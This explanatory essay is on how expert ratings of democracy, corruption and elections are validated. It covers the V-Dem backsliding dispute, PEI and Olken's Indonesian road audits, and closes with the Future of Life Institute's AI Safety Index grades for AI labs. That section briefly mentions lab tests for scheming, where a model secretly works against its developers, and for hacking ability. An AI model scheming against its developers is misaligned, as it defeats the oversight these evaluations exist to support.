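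Little and Meng had warned that their index only summarises trends and should not replace democracy scores for individual countries. An indicator can be useless for ranking China and still show whether ruling parties around the world lose less often. But missing data could also distort the average trend. The median country-year lacks two of the twelve indicators, and Knutsen and colleagues found that data were more often missing where V-Dem's score was falling, so the index may miss some of the decline it was meant to detect. However, this test uses V-Dem's scores as the standard, and their accuracy is in dispute.

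### Looking for growing pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues also tested whether V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic. They argue that V-Dem's method makes this bias unlikely, because experts know their own countries well and answer specific questions on scales that describe each level. But they concede that the statistical model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time.

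Their first test was whether scores had fallen evenly. If experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen in most countries and on most items. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. In the countries that declined, ratings for censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely to fall, and ratings for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities were among the least likely.

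This uneven pattern is good evidence that gloom doesn't explain the large declines. It is weaker evidence against a small bias, because a slight drop in every country's scores would lower the world average but still leave most countries in the group with no clear change. Gloom might also affect some items more than others. For example, experts may more readily take a darker view of censorship than of an election authority's budget.

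Knutsen and colleagues then checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings, which V-Dem lets them revise when they add a new year. If the experts' standards had risen, some should have decided that their earlier scores were too generous. The team compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of the data for 23 items. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed their scores for any item in 2019 or later, and those who had did not consistently lower them.

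However, an expert who becomes stricter but leaves old ratings unchanged would create the false decline that Little and Meng suspect. Experts may revise few ratings only because people rarely reopen finished work. The test rules out a bias that experts notice and apply to past years, but not one that they apply only to new years.

In another test, Knutsen and colleagues checked whether countries' scores had begun to move together by calculating how much each score changed from year to year. The average change was tiny, and the changes differed between countries at least as much as in earlier decades. But a shared error that added the same amount to every country's change would not affect how much the changes differ. It would show only in the average, and a yearly shift too small to notice could add up over a decade to the small decline in dispute.

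Finally, they examined disagreement among the experts. They found no systematic pattern in disagreement about election boycotts, which involve little judgement. Disagreement about whether elections were free and fair was greater for recent years and for less democratic countries. Disagreement shows where ratings are uncertain, but it can't reveal a bias that all experts share.

Knutsen and colleagues also point out that declines over ten-year periods began to become more common in V-Dem's data around 2000, years before academic writing about backsliding took off. The academic literature is therefore unlikely to have set off the decline in scores. News coverage is harder to rule out as a cause, because reported attacks on democracy also became more frequent from about 2000. Real events may have driven both the news and the ratings.

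### Comparing experts with other experts

Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) looked for pessimism another way in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, using 19 waves of Bright Line Watch's surveys on American democracy, most of which included both political scientists and the public. Most of the authors belong to Bright Line Watch, which researchers founded to examine threats to American democracy. They acknowledge that, if experts have become biased, "we might be a part of it".

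The surveys go to about 10,000 political scientists, of whom 500 to 1,000 usually answer. If experts who worry about American democracy were more likely to answer, those who answered many surveys should rate it lower than those who answered one or two. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no such difference.

They also compared experts by their use of Twitter, where political scientists might absorb or spread alarm. In October 2022, the average rating of American democracy on a 100-point scale was 65 among experts who did not use Twitter, 68 among those who used it but rarely posted about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about democracy at least once a week.

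In the summer of 2023, the group asked 544 experts whether they had worked as V-Dem coders or would be willing to. Little and Meng helped design these questions. Experts whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of 13 countries higher than other experts did, and experts who had coded for V-Dem or were willing to rated all 13 higher than unwilling experts did. Most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant, but none suggested that V-Dem attracts pessimists. Only 44 respondents had coded for V-Dem, and too few of them had rated their own country of expertise to allow a comparison of those ratings.

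These comparisons can detect pessimism that is stronger in one group of experts than in another, but not pessimism that all political scientists share, because subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any error they have in common. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might miss a universal shift in standards.

Comparing experts with the public is a more useful test of whether experts have become too pessimistic. Experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did throughout the surveys, and the gap was widest in summer 2023. If experts' pessimism had grown more than the public's, the gap should have narrowed. But both groups could have become too pessimistic, since they follow much of the same news. The surveys also began only in 2017, after the suspected bias would have started, and mainly cover the United States.

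The same data suggest that experts may also share errors because they share a political leaning. On 30 democratic principles, experts' assessments correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters throughout the period. Their agreement with Republican voters was moderate at first and dropped sharply from late 2019. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues think their experts probably lean Democratic, as American academics do in general. But Democratic voters may also have judged these principles more accurately than Republican voters, which would produce the same correlations. An outsider would again need evidence from neither group to tell which explanation is right.

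### What the replies settled

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel and colleagues, several of whom also work on V-Dem, linked countable facts to expert scores so that they could predict a country's score from the facts alone. If the link is the same in every year, identical facts always lead to the same prediction, regardless of the experts' mood. The predictions can still miss a decline that doesn't show up in those facts.

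Part of the dispute is about how to describe a very small change. Weitzel and colleagues concluded that their results supported the conventional view that democracy had declined. But Little and Meng, in their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, found the trend almost identical to the one in their own index, and pointed out that Weitzel and colleagues had themselves called the changes tiny and well within the margins of error.

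According to the reply, none of the critics disputed that measures of electoral competition had stayed flat. Little and Meng conceded that their indicators cover only part of democracy and that more data on civil liberties might reveal a decline. But they still asked why rulers who had weakened people's rights were not staying in power longer.

They welcomed the tests for bias but noted that none directly checked whether all experts' standards had shifted over time. They compared this to a study that controls for many possible causes of a result but may still miss the one that matters.

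Their reply also cites Weidmann's *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (2024), which deals with a more specific risk. Experts often rate a year after it has ended, so a coup this spring could affect how they rate last year. According to Little and Meng, Weidmann found no evidence that experts were more pessimistic when they coded after particular events. This is reassuring about sudden shocks, but less so about a slow change in the general mood, which would affect ratings made both before and after any one event.

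A calculation in the reply shows that if experts wrongly recorded a decline of a fifth of the scale in ten of about 200 countries, the world average would fall by only 0.01. Ten serious errors would therefore explain very little of the global trend, but very slight pessimism among experts on every country could lower the average by the same amount. Such pessimism makes a small fall in the world average much easier to explain than a steep fall in one country's score.

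### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues directly tested whether pessimism about the world affects experts' views of their own countries. As V-Dem researchers, they have an interest in the result, but they preregistered most of their analyses, and Little and Meng commented on the design.

The team added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 round of coding, and 334 experts completed it, about 20 per cent of those eligible. The experts said whether democracy had declined or improved over the past decade, in the world and in the country they knew best. Eighty-eight per cent thought it had declined in the world, and 68 per cent expected it to decline further over the next decade. Those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about the country they knew best.

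That correlation does not show which view influenced the other. An expert on Hungary may be gloomy about the world because of what has happened in Hungary. The researchers therefore randomised the order of the questions. Roughly half the experts answered the question about the world first, which put global decline in their minds before they judged their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards.

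Respondents also said whether restaurants in the country had got better or worse, a subject that should be unrelated to democracy. The table gives average answers on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), with adjacent answer categories 0.25 apart.

| Trend in the expert's country | World question later | World question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
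| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global decline made experts slightly more pessimistic about restaurants. The difference in their views of democracy was smaller and might be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep the global trend from influencing their judgments about their own subject, even if they are less careful about other matters.

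The data don't firmly support that contrast. The two effects differed by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so the effect on democracy may have been as large as the one on restaurants. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. The researchers calculated that it had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, but only a 34 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.05.

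The cue, which psychologists call a prime, was also weak. It was a question about something nearly all the experts already believed, and it gave them no new information. Experts in both groups had been reading about democratic decline for years. The experiment measured the effect of a reminder within a few minutes, whereas Little and Meng are concerned with the effect of a decade of bad news. The result for restaurants shows that the reminder had some effect, but the null result for democracy can't rule out a slower and larger influence.

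The low response rate is less of a problem for the experiment than for the 88 per cent figure, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable regardless of who chose to answer. But if pessimists were more willing to take part, the survey would overstate how pessimistic V-Dem's experts are. Marquardt and colleagues found that experts on declining countries were no more likely to respond than others, and neither were experts whose own ratings had recorded improvements or declines. Experts without a doctorate were less likely to respond. These findings make a serious distortion less likely, though they can't rule out differences that V-Dem does not record.

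The experiment also measured only experts' general impressions, and they had already submitted their V-Dem ratings. To study the ratings, the researchers compared each expert's impressions with how that expert's scores for the country had changed between 2012 and 2023. For the items in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, these changes were more closely related to views of the country than to views of the world. Moving from the most negative to the most positive view was associated with a difference of 0.16 for the country and 0.09 for the world, on a scale from −1 to 1.

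To interpret the global figure, the researchers simulated panels with different outlooks. A panel as pessimistic as the real one would typically record a change of −0.03, and an equally optimistic one would record 0.04. The researchers call the relationship between outlook and recorded change small, and it is small compared with the differences between countries.

The association between these experts' views of the world and their ratings is not small compared with the decline in dispute, because their ratings of the same items changed by an average of only −0.03. If their views had caused the whole association, experts with neutral views would have recorded almost no decline on average. The study doesn't show that their views caused it, and real events in the experts' countries could explain much of it. The study makes it unlikely that bias was large enough to explain steep national declines,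 but it can't rule out a bias large enough to matter for the average.

### What would make a measure objective

Part of the dispute is about what "objective" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes it as the idea that particular perspectives, value judgements, community bias and personal interests should not influence science. Little and Meng's test covers only part of this definition, because it excludes an individual's whims but not a bias that a whole community shares.

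In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) responds to the dispute by distinguishing three aspects of objectivity. She argues that measures of concepts like democracy should have "coherence objectivity", which means that theory, evidence and practical purposes all constrain the measure. She thinks this standard suits such concepts better than the one implicit in Little and Meng's argument.

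Her standard helps explain what is wrong with a perfect score for China. Anyone who followed Little and Meng's rules would arrive at 1.00, but that score conflicts with every plausible theory of democracy and with what historians know about the country. Expert scores do better on both counts. However, coherence is weaker protection against shared error. If the theorists, the raters and the journalists they read all rely on the same reports, their conclusions will fit together even when the reports are wrong.

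Little and Meng suggest asking experts to gather more facts, such as the share of the media that the state owns, instead of rating media freedom as a whole. Such facts are easier to check, but a government that controls private owners through threats would look better than it should.

In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss built a statistical model of human rights that allows standards to change over time. He argued that campaigners had become better at uncovering abuses, so coders who relied on their reports read about more violations and rated governments more harshly. His model can separate harsher reporting from worse behaviour only because it includes some variables that he treats as unaffected by the changing standard. Researchers would have to find such variables before they could use this kind of model for a condition that officials conceal.

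## Checking scores against outside evidence

To find an error that all raters share, researchers need evidence that does not come from those raters. That evidence can agree with the raters and still be wrong if the same thing misled both. The table ranks the usual checks by how independent their evidence is, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What researchers compare with the score | Errors the check can miss |
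|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Their own knowledge of famous cases | Common misconceptions, and any error on an obscure case |
| Agreement with other indices | Another organisation's scores | Errors from shared sources, concepts or raters |
| Agreement with other groups | Opinions of citizens, officials or firms | Errors from shared news and reputation |
| Reported experience | What people say happened to them | Misconduct they did not notice or will not admit |
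| Direct record | An audit, recount or physical measurement | Misconduct that leaves no trace in the record |

### Scores that look right

A score has face validity if it looks right to people who know the case. V-Dem's estimates of political killings in the Netherlands have it, because they are much worse for the Nazi occupation than for other periods. PEI's score of 65.3 for North Korea lacked face validity, so Gelman could dismiss it without collecting any data.

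Checking whether scores match readers' expectations takes little effort and can expose gross mistakes. But a match is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because those expectations and the experts' ratings may both come from a country's reputation. A correct score can also fail the check. If experts discovered that a widely admired election authority had been falsifying results, their low ratings would look like a mistake.

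### Agreement with other indices

PEI's researchers made this comparison in their pilot, which covered elections in twenty countries in the second half of 2012. The Electoral Integrity Project reported in 2013 that Freedom House's ratings for 2010 explained 58 per cent of the variance in the new index. This means that predicting each country's PEI score from its Freedom House rating gave squared errors 58 per cent smaller than guessing the average score every time. The corresponding correlation is 0.76, the square root of 0.58. Because the pilot covered only twenty countries, the true share of variance explained could be anywhere from about 23 to 81 per cent, by the usual approximation.

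The project described the agreement with existing measures as "substantial (although thankfully not total)". Total agreement would have made the new survey redundant, and very low agreement would have cast doubt on it. Partial agreement is hard to interpret because the unexplained 42 per cent could come from errors in PEI, errors in Freedom House's ratings, or real differences between the integrity of an election and the freedom of a country.

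The explained part is ambiguous too. Freedom House's ratings for 2010 cannot reflect how officials ran an election in late 2012. They may predict PEI's scores because countries change slowly, or because PEI's raters went by each country's reputation. The pilot's scores also agreed with the political scientist Judith Kelley's measure of election quality, which used data for 2004.

Indices can agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They may share sources, as when a V-Dem rater looks up a country's Freedom House score. They may share concepts, because people with the same training tend to have the same idea of a good election. They may also share raters. Many of the ratings that Transparency International compiles also go into the World Bank's indicator of corruption, so the two indices agree partly because they average the same numbers.

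A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two equally accurate indices measure the same condition, which has a variance of 1 across countries. Both contain a shared error with variance b², unrelated to the condition, and each has its own independent error with variance s². The correlation between the indices, r, is:

r = (1 + b²) ÷ (1 + b² + s²)

The correlation of either index with the condition itself is:

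1 ÷ √(1 + b² + s²) = √(r ÷ (1 + b²))

Researchers can observe r but not b². The table shows what the r of 0.76 from PEI's pilot would mean for different amounts of shared error.

| Variance of the shared error (b²) | Correlation between the indices | Correlation with the true condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The same agreement could therefore occur with a very good index or a poor one. If b² is 3, the index explains less than a fifth of the variation in the condition it is meant to measure.

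### A procedure for users of the data

Agreement alone is weak evidence, so *Assessing Data Quality* (McMann, Pemstein and colleagues, 2021) combines it with two other assessments. McMann and colleagues designed this procedure for researchers who want to use an existing dataset and tried it out on V-Dem's corruption measures.

The procedure begins with checking content validity, meaning which acts and officials a measure covers. V-Dem has separate items on bribery and theft of public money, and on the executive, the civil service, the legislature and the courts. Most of the ratings behind the World Bank's and Transparency International's indices do not distinguish a minister's kickback from a clerk's bribe, so they are poorly suited to studying petty bribery. In their appendix, McMann and colleagues also use factor analysis to test whether V-Dem's corruption items reflect a single condition.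 If corruption in courts and legislatures rose and fell separately, a combined index would hide the difference.

The next part is to assess how the data were produced, including who the raters were, what they had to judge, and how the researchers combined their answers. Users can look for many problems without knowing the true level of corruption. For example, if two groups of raters gave consistently different answers about the same country and year, at least one group would be wrong.

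The last part is convergent validity, which is whether the scores agree with other evidence. McMann and colleagues compare V-Dem's corruption scores with other indices and with histories of corruption in the United States and Zambia. A historian who has read court files may know things that an index does not contain, but V-Dem's raters may have read that historian's work, in which case the history is not fully independent evidence.

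V-Dem's own researchers applied the procedure to its corruption data and found both advantages and disadvantages compared with other corruption measures. Their assessment is not independent, but they published their data and code for others to check.

The three-part approach clearly improves on reporting a single correlation, because it can reveal faults that a correlation would not. However, a dataset could pass all three parts and still contain a large shared error, since none of them requires a direct record of corruption. The items might cover the concept, the organisers might choose and combine their experts carefully, and other indices might reflect the same mistaken beliefs those experts hold.

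### Asking other people

Researchers can also put the same questions to a different group. PEI's pilot included four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion. Only five of the pilot countries had results from both surveys at the time: Ghana, Mexico, the Netherlands, Romania and Ukraine. The Electoral Integrity Project found this the most compelling comparison on theoretical grounds, but with so few countries it shows only that the experts were not wildly out of line with the public.

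Norris and colleagues call agreement between experts and the public "legitimacy". The name fits because the comparison shows whether citizens would recognise the experts' verdict as fair. Citizens and experts might agree because they have watched the same television news. A second group adds more if its members know something the experts do not. Election officials do, so their agreement with PEI's experts about vote buying is more informative than the public's, though officials also have a reputation to protect.

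The questions researchers ask also matter. In *What Can Firm and Household Surveys Tell Us About Expert Assessments*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach contrasts expert ratings of corruption with surveys of firms and households, which mostly deal with actual experience. If researchers ask a shopkeeper whether an official demanded money from her in the past year, rather than how corrupt her country is, they get a report of something that did or did not happen instead of another perception.

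### Bribery in African countries

*Are international databases on corruption reliable* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2010) tested experts' views against ordinary people's reports. In household surveys in eight African countries between 2001 and 2003, more than 35,000 people described their own experience of petty corruption in dealings with government offices. About 350 experts from Africa and from richer countries gave their views on the same subject in parallel "mirror surveys".

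The experts overestimated how common petty bribery was. According to innovations-report's *Reliability of corruption indicators*, which reproduces a press release from the researchers' institute, their views agreed with the global corruption indices, and their errors were larger for countries that ranked badly. The researchers attribute part of the error to ideological bias.

In this case, a researcher who compared the experts only with the global indices would have wrongly concluded that the experts were right. The larger errors for badly ranked countries suggest that reputation influenced the estimates, since an expert who relies on reputation will exaggerate most where the reputation is worst.

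Household reports also have weaknesses. Paying a bribe may be illegal or embarrassing, so some people will deny it, which makes experts look more mistaken than they are. Households also rarely know whether a minister took a commission on a port contract. The same expert score could therefore be invalid as a measure of bribery among clerks but valid as a measure of corruption among ministers.

Economists have also compared perception indices with reported bribery across a wider range of countries. Reported experience predicted the indices weakly at best. Countries with higher incomes, democratic institutions or a Protestant tradition were rated less corrupt than their residents' reports implied. The indices seemed to reflect the total amount of corruption as well as its frequency, which makes large countries look more corrupt. If one official in a thousand causes a scandal each year, a country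 with ten times as many officials will have ten times as many scandals for experts to read about.

Such errors are especially harmful when researchers use the scores to study causes. Suppose experts assume that a country with a growing economy must have become better governed. They will rate the country as less corrupt as its economy grows, and researchers using those ratings will conclude that growth reduces corruption, even if officials take as many bribes as before.

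### Missing money in Indonesian roads

The most thorough comparison of perceptions with a direct record is *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Olken. It covers road projects in 477 villages on the Indonesian island of Java and tests the perceptions of villagers rather than experts. The villagers lived near the road and some had helped to build it, so they saw more of the project than an outside expert would, but few would have known how to inspect the work.

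Each project cost about 8,800 dollars and produced a road of rock, sand and gravel between half a kilometre and three kilometres long. A village committee received the money, bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. To estimate the real cost, Olken's engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places in every road and measured the materials in them. They scaled up the results by the road's length and width. They also built four test roads to find out how much material normally gets lost during construction. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers in other villages, without telling them about the road study, and asked workers about their wages. Olken then calculated:

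missing expenditures = log(reported spending) − log(estimated real cost)

The average was 0.24, so between a fifth and a quarter of reported spending was unaccounted for. The exact level depends on the assumed losses during construction, but these assumptions hardly affect the differences between villages, so Olken relied mainly on the differences.

Near the end of construction, Olken had interviewers ask 3,691 villagers how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the project. The choices ran from "none" to "very high". About 9 per cent of villagers did not answer. Many of those who declined seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption, so in one version of the analysis he counted them with the people who saw some likelihood of it. Together the two groups made up 36 per cent.

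The villagers' perceptions contained only a little information about the missing money. A 10 per cent increase in missing expenditures, from 0.24 to 0.264, raised the probability that a villager reported any corruption by 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, people in a village where missing expenditures were 0.4 would be only about 2.5 percentage points more likely to report corruption than people in a village where they were 0.2.

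Olken tested whether errors in his measurements explained this weak relationship. He randomly split each road's holes and price quotes into two halves, made a separate estimate from each half, and used one estimate to correct for noise in the other. The coefficient rose only from 0.109 to 0.128, so the relationship appears to be weak mostly because the perceptions were inaccurate.

Olken also had to adjust for differences in how villagers used the answer scale. All respondents rated the likelihood of corruption involving Indonesia's president, so their answers about her served much like an anchoring vignette. The link between perceptions and missing money was too weak to distinguish from chance until he made this adjustment, which strengthened it. The link remained after he also controlled for villagers' views of the village head, the village parliament and the subdistrict staff. The villagers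 therefore knew something specific about the road and were not just reporting how corrupt they thought their village was.

The direction of the villagers' error is less certain than its size. They seem to have underestimated corruption, since almost two-thirds said there was no likelihood of it, while on average a large share of the money was missing. But categories like "low" and "high" do not correspond to specific amounts of money, and Olken does not claim to know whether perceptions were right on average.

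#### Where the officials hid the money

A committee can cover up theft by overstating the price or the quantity of its materials. Olken found that villagers' suspicions followed overstated prices closely, but had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to overstated quantities. Villagers know what sand costs, but even a trained engineer can't tell how much of it is in a road without measuring.

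Overstated quantities accounted for almost all of the missing money. Reported quantities exceeded the engineers' estimates by 0.24 on the same logarithmic scale, whereas reported prices were on average slightly below the surveyors'. Olken suggests that officials chose the method that villagers were least able to detect. If so, officials partly caused the weak link between perceptions and reality, and perceptions might have been fairly accurate if the committees had chosen their method of stealing at random.

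#### Suspicion as a cause of honesty

Among villagers judging the same road, men and the better educated consistently reported more corruption, and relatives of the project's head reported less. Reports were more sensitive to schooling than to the amount of money missing. Olken estimates that the probability of reporting corruption rose by about 2 per cent with a 10 per cent increase in schooling, but by only 0.8 per cent with a 10 per cent increase in the missing money.

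These differences seem to reflect what people believed more than what they were willing to say. In one part of the study, interviewers told a randomly chosen group of villagers that the answers would be summarized at a village meeting. This group reported about as much corruption as villagers who were told only that their answers were confidential. This is modest evidence because both groups stayed anonymous and the experiment had only 630 participants.

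Beliefs about corruption can also change how much of it occurs. Villagers who thought the president might be corrupt had 58 per cent higher odds of attending the meetings where officials accounted for the road money. This may explain Olken's most surprising result, about villages with several ethnic groups. The table compares a village with no ethnic diversity with the most diverse village in the sample.

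| Measure | Difference in the most diverse village |
|---|---|
| Perceived corruption | 0.65 to 1 standard deviation higher |
| Missing expenditures | 0.73 standard deviations lower |

People in diverse villages trusted their neighbours less, and attendance at the accountability meetings was 22 per cent higher there. Olken suggests that distrust made people suspect more corruption, watch officials more closely and so prevent some of it. The evidence is only suggestive, because diverse villages were rare in the sample and may differ in other ways. But the two measures would have led a researcher to opposite conclusions about diversity and corruption. Studies of whole countries had used perceptions to show that diversity goes with more corruption, and the villagers' perceptions would have supported that finding.

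#### Would perceptions have detected an audit?

The villages were part of an experiment that Olken designed to reduce corruption. In some villages, people learned in advance that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, whereas the usual chance was 4 per cent. This reduced missing expenditures by about 8 percentage points (Olken 2005, *Monitoring Corruption*). In other villages, organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings, sometimes with anonymous comment forms, but this had little effect on missing expenditures.

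In the audited villages, the corruption that villagers perceived fell much less than missing expenditures did, and the fall was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Where organisers had handed out invitations to meetings, perceived corruption rose, and in some versions the rise was significant. If Olken had relied on perceptions alone, he would probably have concluded that audits did little and that inviting people to meetings made corruption worse.

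Ratings can be misleading when used to judge a reform, because a reform that encourages people to look for misconduct can worsen an institution's reputation without any change in its conduct.

### When ratings follow the facts

These comparisons suggest that accuracy depends heavily on whether raters can see the practice they are rating. Olken's villagers could judge prices but not quantities. Disagreement among PEI's experts fits the same pattern. Martinez i Coma and Van Ham report in *How seriously should we take the opinions of academics and experts* that experts differed more on technical questions and on those for which information may not be public, such as voter registration and campaign finance.

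Officials can learn to keep misconduct away from what raters look at, just as they can learn to keep it out of countable facts. A government that expects experts to watch polling stations may interfere with the voter register instead. To guard against this, researchers need a record of the parts of a practice that are hardest to see.

Feedback probably also helps. Villagers learn the price of sand whenever they buy it, but nobody tells them how much sand a road contains. Olken lists several studies in which perceptions did track an objective measure, including one in which school principals evaluated their teachers. Principals see teachers at work every week and pupils' results every year, so they have many chances to correct a mistaken opinion. Experts on vote counting rarely get such chances. However, these studies did not vary the amount of feedback, so its importance is only a plausible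 inference from them.

General reputation can distort ratings even when raters can see the facts for themselves. Olken cites research by Lori Beaman and colleagues on village leaders in India, which found that women provided better public services than men but villagers were less satisfied with them. The villagers used the services themselves, so lack of access can't easily explain the result. African experts' exaggerated estimates for countries with bad rankings may have a similar cause.

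A direct record can be useful without covering every case, because auditing a small random sample would be enough to estimate how closely ratings follow the facts and in which direction they err. Each government audit in the road study cost about 500 dollars, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised experiments.

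The sample has to be random, or at least not depend on suspicion. Olken's engineers measured roads whether or not anyone had complained about them. Election recounts usually happen because a losing party demands one and a court or commission is independent enough to order it. So recounts are likely to be missing where fraud is worst, and comparing PEI's scores with them could make the scores look better or worse than they are. Partial recounts at randomly chosen polling stations would be a much better test, as long as the officials who counted the votes did not control the ballots until the recount.

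## How AI labs are rated today

Outsiders who rate the safety practices of AI companies rely mostly on documents the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the rating most similar to the expert-perception surveys of political science, because a panel of specialists grades each company and the organisers average the grades. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral.

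### From evidence to grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for managing severe risks), existential safety (its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each indicator covers one topic, like an item in V-Dem or PEI, but the institute's staff use it to organize the facts they collect about each company, and nobody answers it on a scale.

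The staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public sources, such as research papers, news reports and the system cards in which companies describe a model's tests and limitations. The institute also emailed the companies 35 questions on subjects they rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not.

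The staff then arranged the evidence in about 85 pages of grading sheets and sent them to seven reviewers. Six are academics: Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Yi Zeng, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Robert Trager, who joined for this edition. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Each reviewer graded all the companies, from A to F, in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, so risk assessment, which covers the company's tests, makes up a sixth of it.

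### The grades

The table compares this edition with the previous one, from December 2025. The earlier overall scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the earlier risk assessment grades come from the institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 |
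|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | C+ | B |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 (D) | F | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 (D-) | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not rated | F | Not rated |

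The letter grades make some small changes look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 points, and the institute marked the change with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 points and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither got an arrow because their letter grades stayed the same.

A single reviewer could have caused OpenAI's drop. If four reviewers graded each domain, one of them giving OpenAI a C+ instead of a B in one domain would lower its overall score by 0.03 (0.7 ÷ 4 ÷ 6 = 0.03). The drop could also have come from Trager's arrival or from the two indicators, on major incidents and military use, that the institute added to the current-harms domain. But on the same assumption, no single changed grade could explain xAI's loss of 0.52 points.

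A stable average can also hide larger changes in individual domains. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grade for information sharing slipped, but small improvements in the other four domains kept its overall score almost unchanged.

Grades for risk assessment fell at six of the eight companies that appear in both editions. The companies' tests may have become less adequate for their new models, or the panel may have become stricter. The grades alone can't distinguish between these explanations, a problem they share with V-Dem's expert ratings.

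News coverage can also misreport the results. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated article from the news agency AFP, said that all nine companies were failing to deal with existential threats. Six got an F in that domain, but Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D.

### How evaluation rigour enters the grades

Evaluation rigour is how well a lab's tests could detect the dangerous capabilities or behaviour they look for. The index covers it through the six indicators for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to judge "implemented assessments, not stated commitments" here. The table summarises the evidence the reviewers received.

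| Indicator | What it covers | Evidence on the nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons | Long entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, a shorter one for xAI, almost nothing for the rest |
| Elicitation | How clearly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | Entries for the same five companies |
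| Human uplift trials | Controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm | None for the models under review |
| Independent review | Outside experts who check the company's own tests and conclusions | None at any company |
| External testing before release | Who tested the model, with what access and how much freedom | Four companies describe such tests |
| Bug bounties | Rewards for outsiders who find ways to make a model misbehave | Programmes at five companies, though xAI's excludes model behaviour |

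The entries for the leading companies contain useful detail. On hacking, for example, the sheet lists the exercises that Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.7, the number of attempts it allowed and the results. The model solved 96 per cent of one set of hacking puzzles. The sheet also includes Anthropic's warning that the latest models have mastered nearly all tests of this type. Such tests can no longer show which of two strong models is more dangerous, so a reviewer has reason to look for harder ones.

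Other entries give much less detail. For Anthropic's tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, the sheet lists "evaluation design", "quantitative benchmarks" and "design rationale" as methodological details but describes none of them. Reviewers could follow a link to the system card, but that is also the company's account. They could not see how long staff tried to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacked it, or what staff did when a result looked alarming.

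Most evidence from outside testers also passes through the companies. OpenAI lets testers publish their own evaluations of a model after its release, but it must approve what they publish about tests done before release, and it has the final say on which findings appear in its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of what testers found. The Future of Life Institute points out that both companies pay outside testers, though some of OpenAI's testers decline the money. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results.

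The choice of models also affects which evidence counts. Anthropic had run uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these trials count, because the models under review were newer. This standard is fair for judging whether anyone tested the newest model in this way, but less useful for judging whether a company knows how to run such a trial.

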